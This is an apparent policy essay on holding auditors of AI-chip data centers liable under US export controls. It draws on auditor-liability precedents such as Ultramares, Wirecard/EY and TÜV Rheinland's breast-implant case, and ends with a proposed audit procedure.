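Under the EU's rules, the audited company runs the tender and evaluates the bids. Its audit committee oversees the selection, and the company must be able to show the regulator that the process was fair. A data-center operator that selected its auditor this way could still shop for a lenient one.

Rotation may even make it easier for an operator to hide that it is shopping for a lenient auditor, because a scheduled change doesn't raise the questions that a dismissal after a bad report would. BIS could prevent this by drawing the successor from a roster. If operators keep the choice, BIS could at least require them to disclose every firm they approached and to let the outgoing auditor tell BIS directly about any unresolved dispute.

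## Making auditors liable for violations they miss

Rotation and assignment reduce what an auditor loses by reporting a violation. Liability instead raises what it loses if a missed violation comes to light, which is L in the inequality q × V > p × L. The operator could still choose and pay its auditor, and the government would not need to run a fund. But liability deters an auditor only if the auditor can pay and someone can prove that it did wrong.

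### Fraud, negligence and strict liability

A liability rule has to define what counts as the auditor's fault. The table applies the main standards to the Malaysian auditor who never looked past the customer's entry in the company register.

| Standard | When the auditor is liable | The Malaysian auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | It stated something that it did not honestly believe | Liable only if it suspected a Chinese parent and vouched for the customer anyway |
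| Negligence | It took less care than a competent auditor would have | Liable if a competent auditor would have traced the holding company's owner |
| Strict liability | It missed a violation, however careful it was | Liable if the parent is Chinese and the customer is over the threshold |

Some laws also single out gross negligence, an especially serious lapse of care.

The sanction is a separate choice. A fine goes to the government, and damages go to whoever lost money. An auditor that loses accreditation loses future work, as when BIS revokes a testing laboratory's qualification. Criminal charges can lead to prison for individuals and can drive away a firm's clients before any verdict, as happened to Andersen.

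### Why damages fit export control badly

Courts calculate damages from the victim's loss. Suppose a forbidden customer rents all 5,000 chips in Malaysia for a year at an illustrative $2 an hour each. It pays the operator $87.6 million, and nobody records a financial loss. The harm to the United States is whatever a Chinese company or military gained from the computing, which no court could value with any confidence.

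The operator may have a loss that a court can measure. If its customer deceived it and BIS then cut off chips worth $10 million a year, the operator could sue the auditor for missing the deception. But if the operator knew about the customer's Chinese parent company, it would be suing over its own violation, and courts generally reject such claims. Damages would therefore not punish auditors who helped dishonest operators.

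A fine avoids both problems because Congress can set the amount in advance and BIS can collect it without showing a financial loss.

### Penalties under current US law

The Export Control Reform Act forbids false or misleading statements to the Commerce Department, including statements made "indirectly through any other person". This would cover such statements in an auditor's report that reaches the department through the operator. The act also forbids aiding or abetting someone else's violation. The civil penalty can reach $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A willful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. A separate federal law on false statements carries up to five years in prison.

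These penalties could be large. At about $34,000 each, the average price of Megaspeed's imports, the Malaysian operator's 5,000 chips would have cost about $170 million. If BIS treated their purchase as the transaction, the maximum civil penalty would be twice that, or $340 million. Courts have also let export officials impose civil penalties without proving intent.

An auditor who reports only that the operator collected ownership documents has made no false statement, even if the documents are worthless. Missing a violation also may not count as aiding it. BIS would have a stronger case against auditors if it required them to name each customer's ultimate owner, because that statement could be false.

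The False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its loss from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money or causes someone else to make one. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A FedRAMP assessor could be liable if its false report helped a cloud company get paid by an agency. An operator that submits an audit to BIS is asking for chips, not federal money, so the act would not normally apply.

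The False Claims Act could apply if the government paid the auditor. In 2025 the Supreme Court held, in *Wisconsin Bell v. United States ex rel. Heath*, that requests to a fund for school internet access were claims under the act because the Treasury had supplied some of the money, although most of it came from telephone companies. A common fund for audits might need some federal money for the act to cover it. If a court treated the Malaysian auditor's whole $400,000 fee as the government's loss, triple damages would be $1.2 million. If reporting a violation would cost the auditor $1 million in expected fees, those damages would deter it from hiding the violation only if the chance of exposure were above 83%. If BIS assigned the auditor, which cut the expected cost of reporting to $100,000 in the earlier calculation, a chance above 8.3% would be enough.

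The act also pays whistleblowers part of the money recovered, usually 15% to 30%. A junior auditor whose superior deleted a finding about the customer's owner would have a financial reason to report the deletion, which raises p.

### Lenders and the rule in *Ultramares*

An operator's lenders may lose money if they rely on a bad audit. US courts have been wary of letting such outsiders sue auditors for negligence since *Ultramares v. Touche*, a 1931 decision of New York's highest court. Touche, Niven & Co. had certified accounts that put the net worth of Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, at more than $1 million when the company was insolvent. The auditor supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders. Ultramares relied on one when it lent Stern money, which it lost when Stern went bankrupt.

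Judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected the negligence claim because it could expose auditors to liability "for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But the court ordered a new trial on fraud, reasoning that an auditor who certifies accounts without a genuine belief in them may be liable to anyone deceived.

New York courts later allowed outsiders to sue an auditor for negligence if the auditor knew they were relying on its work for a particular purpose and had dealt with them in some way. BIS could apply this by requiring auditors to address their reports to BIS and accept a duty of care toward it. BIS could then bring a claim, but it would still need a fine because it has no financial loss to recover.

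### Investors against EY

German law is restrictive too. The commercial code limits claims for a careless audit to the audited company, even though the auditor knows that others will read its opinion, according to a judgment reproduced by Omnilex (2018). But an appeal court in Dresden ruled that an auditor who breaches the criminal ban on false audit reports can owe damages to an investor (OLG Dresden, 2019).

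Wirecard's shareholders have pursued EY because it is solvent. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has ranked their claims in the insolvency behind those of ordinary creditors (Reiter and Kleinmann, *No money for Wirecard shareholders from insolvency estate*, 2026). US investors dropped their proposed class action in November 2025 after telling the court there was no money to recover (Bloomberg Law, *Wirecard Investors Drop Fraud Case as Recovery Money Fizzles Out*, 2025). They had also dropped their claims against EY's German affiliate.

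Heuking (2025) reports that several thousand investors in Germany joined a model case, in which one court decides questions common to many lawsuits. In February 2025 the Bavarian court handling it excluded the claims against EY, Wirecard's auditor. The model case covered only false information to the capital market, and Wirecard's executives, not EY, had published the accounts. The ruling was therefore narrower than a finding that EY was not liable, which is how Poltz (2025) reported it in *Wirecard scandal*.

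The Federal Court of Justice rejected the investors' appeals in a decision reported in October 2026. Shareholders can still sue EY for breaching its duties as an auditor, according to *Bundesgerichtshof* (Knauth, 2026). Their lawyers want to resume the suspended lawsuits (*BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard*, 2026). The law on model cases now expressly includes audit opinions, but the change came too late for these investors.

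Two other claimants have made more progress. In February 2026 the Federal Court of Justice let a bank that had lent to Wirecard proceed against EY without waiting for the model case (Glade Michel Wirtz, *Zum Anwendungsbereich des KapMuG*, 2026). Wirecard's insolvency administrator, who is seeking €1.5 billion from EY, won access to EY's audit files in December 2025 (heise online, *Wirecard scandal*), five and a half years after Wirecard collapsed. BIS would have the same difficulty proving negligence unless its rules gave it the auditor's working papers from the start.

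Delay also weakens deterrence. At an interest rate of 8%, a $20 million penalty that the auditor expects to pay in ten years is worth about $9.3 million today.

### Germany's cap on damages

Even a successful claim may recover little. Wirecard's insolvency administrator is claiming €1.5 billion from EY, 375 times the cap for a single audit. When EY audited Wirecard, German law limited an auditor's liability to €4 million for each audit of a listed company, according to Baker McKenzie's *Unlimited liability for auditors in Germany* (2020). The cap applied even to gross negligence, though not to intentional breaches.

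The reform after the scandal raised the liability cap to €16 million, effective July 2021, and removed it for gross negligence in audits of listed companies, as Baker McKenzie's *The impact of the FISG for auditors in Germany* (2021) explains. A court now has to decide whether a lapse was ordinary or gross negligence, and hundreds of millions of euros may depend on the decision.

### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants

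The closest precedent for a data-center auditor may be TÜV Rheinland, a German firm that certified breast implants. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired and paid TÜV to assess its quality system, as European law required before PIP could sell implants. PIP secretly filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone. It went bankrupt and could not compensate the women affected, AP reports, so they sought compensation from TÜV.

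French courts disagreed for ten years about what TÜV should have done. A court in Toulon found it liable in 2013 and ordered it to pay €53 million to six distributors and 1,600 women (DW, *French court rules against regulator TUV Rhineland*). An appeal court cleared it in 2015. TÜV had argued that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the breast implants themselves (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015). France's highest court overturned that decision in 2018, and TÜV responded that the fraud had been "undetectable" (Medical Xpress, 2018).

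An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence disagreed in February 2021. It pointed to an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorized supplier and the number of implants it made, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). A Paris court also found TÜV negligent that May. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* reports that France's highest court confirmed in 2023 that TÜV had failed in its duties of "control, prudence and vigilance".

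A German patient sued on much the same facts and lost. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in her case in February 2017 that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read the manufacturer's business records. The certifier did have to take all necessary steps once evidence suggested that a product might break the rules. Germany's top civil court dismissed her claim four months later.

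A data-center auditor could compare quantities too. If customer contracts account for 3,000 chips but the electricity bills show all 5,000 running at full power, somebody may be using the other 2,000. Whether an auditor is negligent for not reading those bills depends on whether anyone has told auditors to read them. It took a decade to settle whether TÜV had been negligent because its duties were unclear.

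### An auditor with $5 million

In the base case, the Malaysian auditor puts $1 million of expected fees at risk by reporting a violation. With a 5% chance of exposure, L has to exceed $20 million. Suppose the auditor is a specialist firm with $5 million in assets. It cannot lose money it doesn't have, so silence costs it at most

0.05 × $5 million = $250,000

Suppose an audit firm has $5 million in assets and gains $1 million by missing a violation. Raising the fine from $20 million to $200 million would not deter the firm any more, because either fine would bankrupt it. To deter the firm, the probability of being fined would have to exceed $1 million ÷ $5 million, or 20%.

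A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full amount it owes. Such a party treats any penalty larger than its assets as equal to them, so it takes too little care, according to the economist Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A legal cap on damages has the same effect. In 2025, Italy introduced a cap for members of companies' boards of auditors, which supervise management. For members whose fees exceed €50,000, it limits damages to ten times the fee, except in cases of fraud, according to CMS's *New limits on the liability of statutory auditors* (2025).

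| Most the auditor can lose | Chance of exposure needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| $4 million (ten times the fee, as under Italy's cap) | 25% |
| $5 million (the specialist's assets) | 20% |
| $16 million (Germany's cap, treating euros as dollars) | 6.25% |
| $20 million | 5% |

BIS could raise p, the chance that a missed violation is exposed, to 20% by repeating one audit in five, if each repeat audit exposed 80% of the violations the first one missed. If repeat audits exposed only 20% of missed hidden owners, BIS would have to repeat nearly four audits in five to reach the same p for those violations.

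A potential loss of $4 million, which this firm could pay, is enough to deter an auditor who counts only a 20% profit on the lost fees. Losing accreditation would also cost the firm future income that its current assets don't include. If it audits eight similar sites, a five-year exclusion would cost it $16 million in fees. Adding its $5 million in assets brings L to $21 million, just above the threshold. BIS would also have to exclude the responsible partners, or they could open a new firm.

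### Insurance and bonds

A government could require auditors to carry insurance. This would guarantee money to pay claims, but it could weaken deterrence. Suppose an auditor buys a $20 million policy and pays the first $2 million of any claim itself. If the claim also raised its premiums by $1.5 million in total, the auditor would lose $3.5 million, less than the $5 million it could lose without insurance. Policies usually exclude fraud, but an auditor who found a violation and left no record of it might look merely careless, in which case the insurer would pay.

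Insurance works better if the insurer checks the auditor's work. In this example, a missed violation would cost the insurer $18 million if it were discovered. If one audit in ten missed a violation and 5% of those violations were later discovered, the insurer would expect to pay $90,000 per audit. Spending $50,000 on a second reviewer would therefore be worthwhile if it prevented most of the claims. An auditor might look for a lenient insurer, but such an insurer would lose money. BIS would have to make full insurance compulsory, because Shavell found that judgment-proof parties have little reason to buy it voluntarily, since part of the premium covers losses they would never have paid.

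A bond is money that is forfeited after a serious failure by the auditor. Either the auditor deposits the money or a bonding company guarantees it. BIS could collect the bond even if the auditor had no assets in the United States. But if the firm takes the deposit from its own $5 million, L stays at $5 million. A guarantee adds to L only if the bonding company can recover the money from someone, such as the firm's owners.

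BIS could also build a bond out of fees. If it withheld half the firm's assumed profit, or $40,000 a year from each of eight audits, the bond would reach $1.6 million after five years. L would rise to $6.6 million, but the chance of exposure needed for deterrence would fall only to about 15%. Withholding more would deter better, but a small firm would then struggle to pay its staff.

### Refusals, prices and firms that leave

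Strict liability would frighten careful auditors too. Suppose that even after a thorough audit there is a 3% chance that a customer has a hidden Chinese parent, and a 5% chance that such a parent comes to light. With a $20 million penalty, the expected cost of passing the site is

0.03 × 0.05 × $20 million = $30,000

The operator could absorb this cost, which comes to $6 a chip. But the specialist auditor would face a 0.15% chance of bankruptcy with every audit, or about 6% over five years of auditing eight sites. It might refuse to pass any customer with a complicated ownership structure, even an innocent one, or return to ordinary security audits.

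The European Commission took the risk of firms leaving seriously enough to recommend limiting auditors' liability in June 2008. It considered unlimited liability combined with insufficient insurance "no longer tenable", according to *Audit firms’ liability cap recommended by European Commission*. The recommendation excluded intentional breaches. But Liability Risk and Insurance's *Auditors liability cap reject by EC* reports that the Commission once turned down the largest firms' request for a cap. The commissioner for financial services called unlimited liability a "quality driver" and argued that auditors who did their job properly had nothing to fear.

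That is true only if courts can tell afterward whether an auditor did a proper job. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was. A few logins from Shanghai may look ordinary among 100,000 others, but they look like an obvious warning once everyone knows who owned the customer.

Officials may also hesitate to punish a firm that would be hard to replace. After Andersen collapsed, only four large accounting firms remained. When KPMG admitted in 2005 to helping clients evade taxes, prosecutors deferred prosecution in return for $456 million and outside monitoring. The attorney general said that a conviction can hurt innocent workers. Germany's regulator likewise let EY keep its existing clients. If auditors know that BIS will never use its heaviest penalty, that penalty adds nothing to L. BIS would do better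 with smaller penalties it is willing to use, such as a one-year ban on taking on new sites or the suspension of one partner.

### Writing down what the auditor must do

A negligence standard addresses several of these objections, because an auditor who does the required work is not liable even if a violation is found later. Shavell also found that it can work where strict liability fails, because a firm with modest assets may still take care if doing so removes its liability entirely. But the auditor has to know in advance what care requires, so BIS would have to write an audit procedure.

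With a written procedure, BIS could also penalize a skipped step without first discovering a violation. Suppose tracing the customers' owners takes 200 hours and costs the Malaysian auditor $50,000. If BIS reads one audit file in four and fines the auditor $400,000 for leaving out this step, skipping it costs $100,000 on average:

0.25 × $400,000 = $100,000

Doing the work costs the auditor less than skipping it, and a firm with $5 million can pay the fine. One inspector would spend half their time reading ten of the 40 files each year, at 80 hours per file. An auditor could still trace the owner and hide what it found, but it would have to falsify the file, and falsification is easier to prove as fraud than a failure to look is.

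For the Malaysian site, a workable duty could have these elements:

1. The auditor gets the chips' serial numbers from the exporter, checks a random sample of racks chosen that morning and explains every mismatch.
2. For every customer that rented more than 50 chips at any time in the past 12 months, the auditor names the ultimate owner and cites the document that proves it. A holding company is not an ultimate owner.
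3. The auditor compares each of these customers' contracts with bank payments and login records, and compares total chip use with electricity bills.
4. If anything contradicts the operator's account, the auditor investigates it and records the outcome, even if no listed step covers it.
5. The auditor reports violations, unproven owners and refused access to BIS and the operator at the same time.
6. The auditor keeps its working papers for ten years, opens them to BIS on request and accepts BIS's penalties as a condition of doing the work.

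The fourth element prevents the procedure from becoming a checklist that a clever operator can prepare for. It resembles the duty the EU's Court of Justice described for TÜV. Because it leaves some room for judging auditors in hindsight, BIS should list common warning signs, such as a stranger paying a customer's bills.

An auditor that followed these steps and still missed the Chinese parent company would owe nothing. One that skipped a step would pay the fixed fine, and would lose its accreditation after repeated failures. One that knowingly left out a finding would lose its accreditation at once and could face prosecution.

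If the holding company is registered in a country that keeps ownership secret, the auditor lists the owner as unproven instead of passing the customer or failing the whole site. BIS then decides whether the operator may keep serving that customer.
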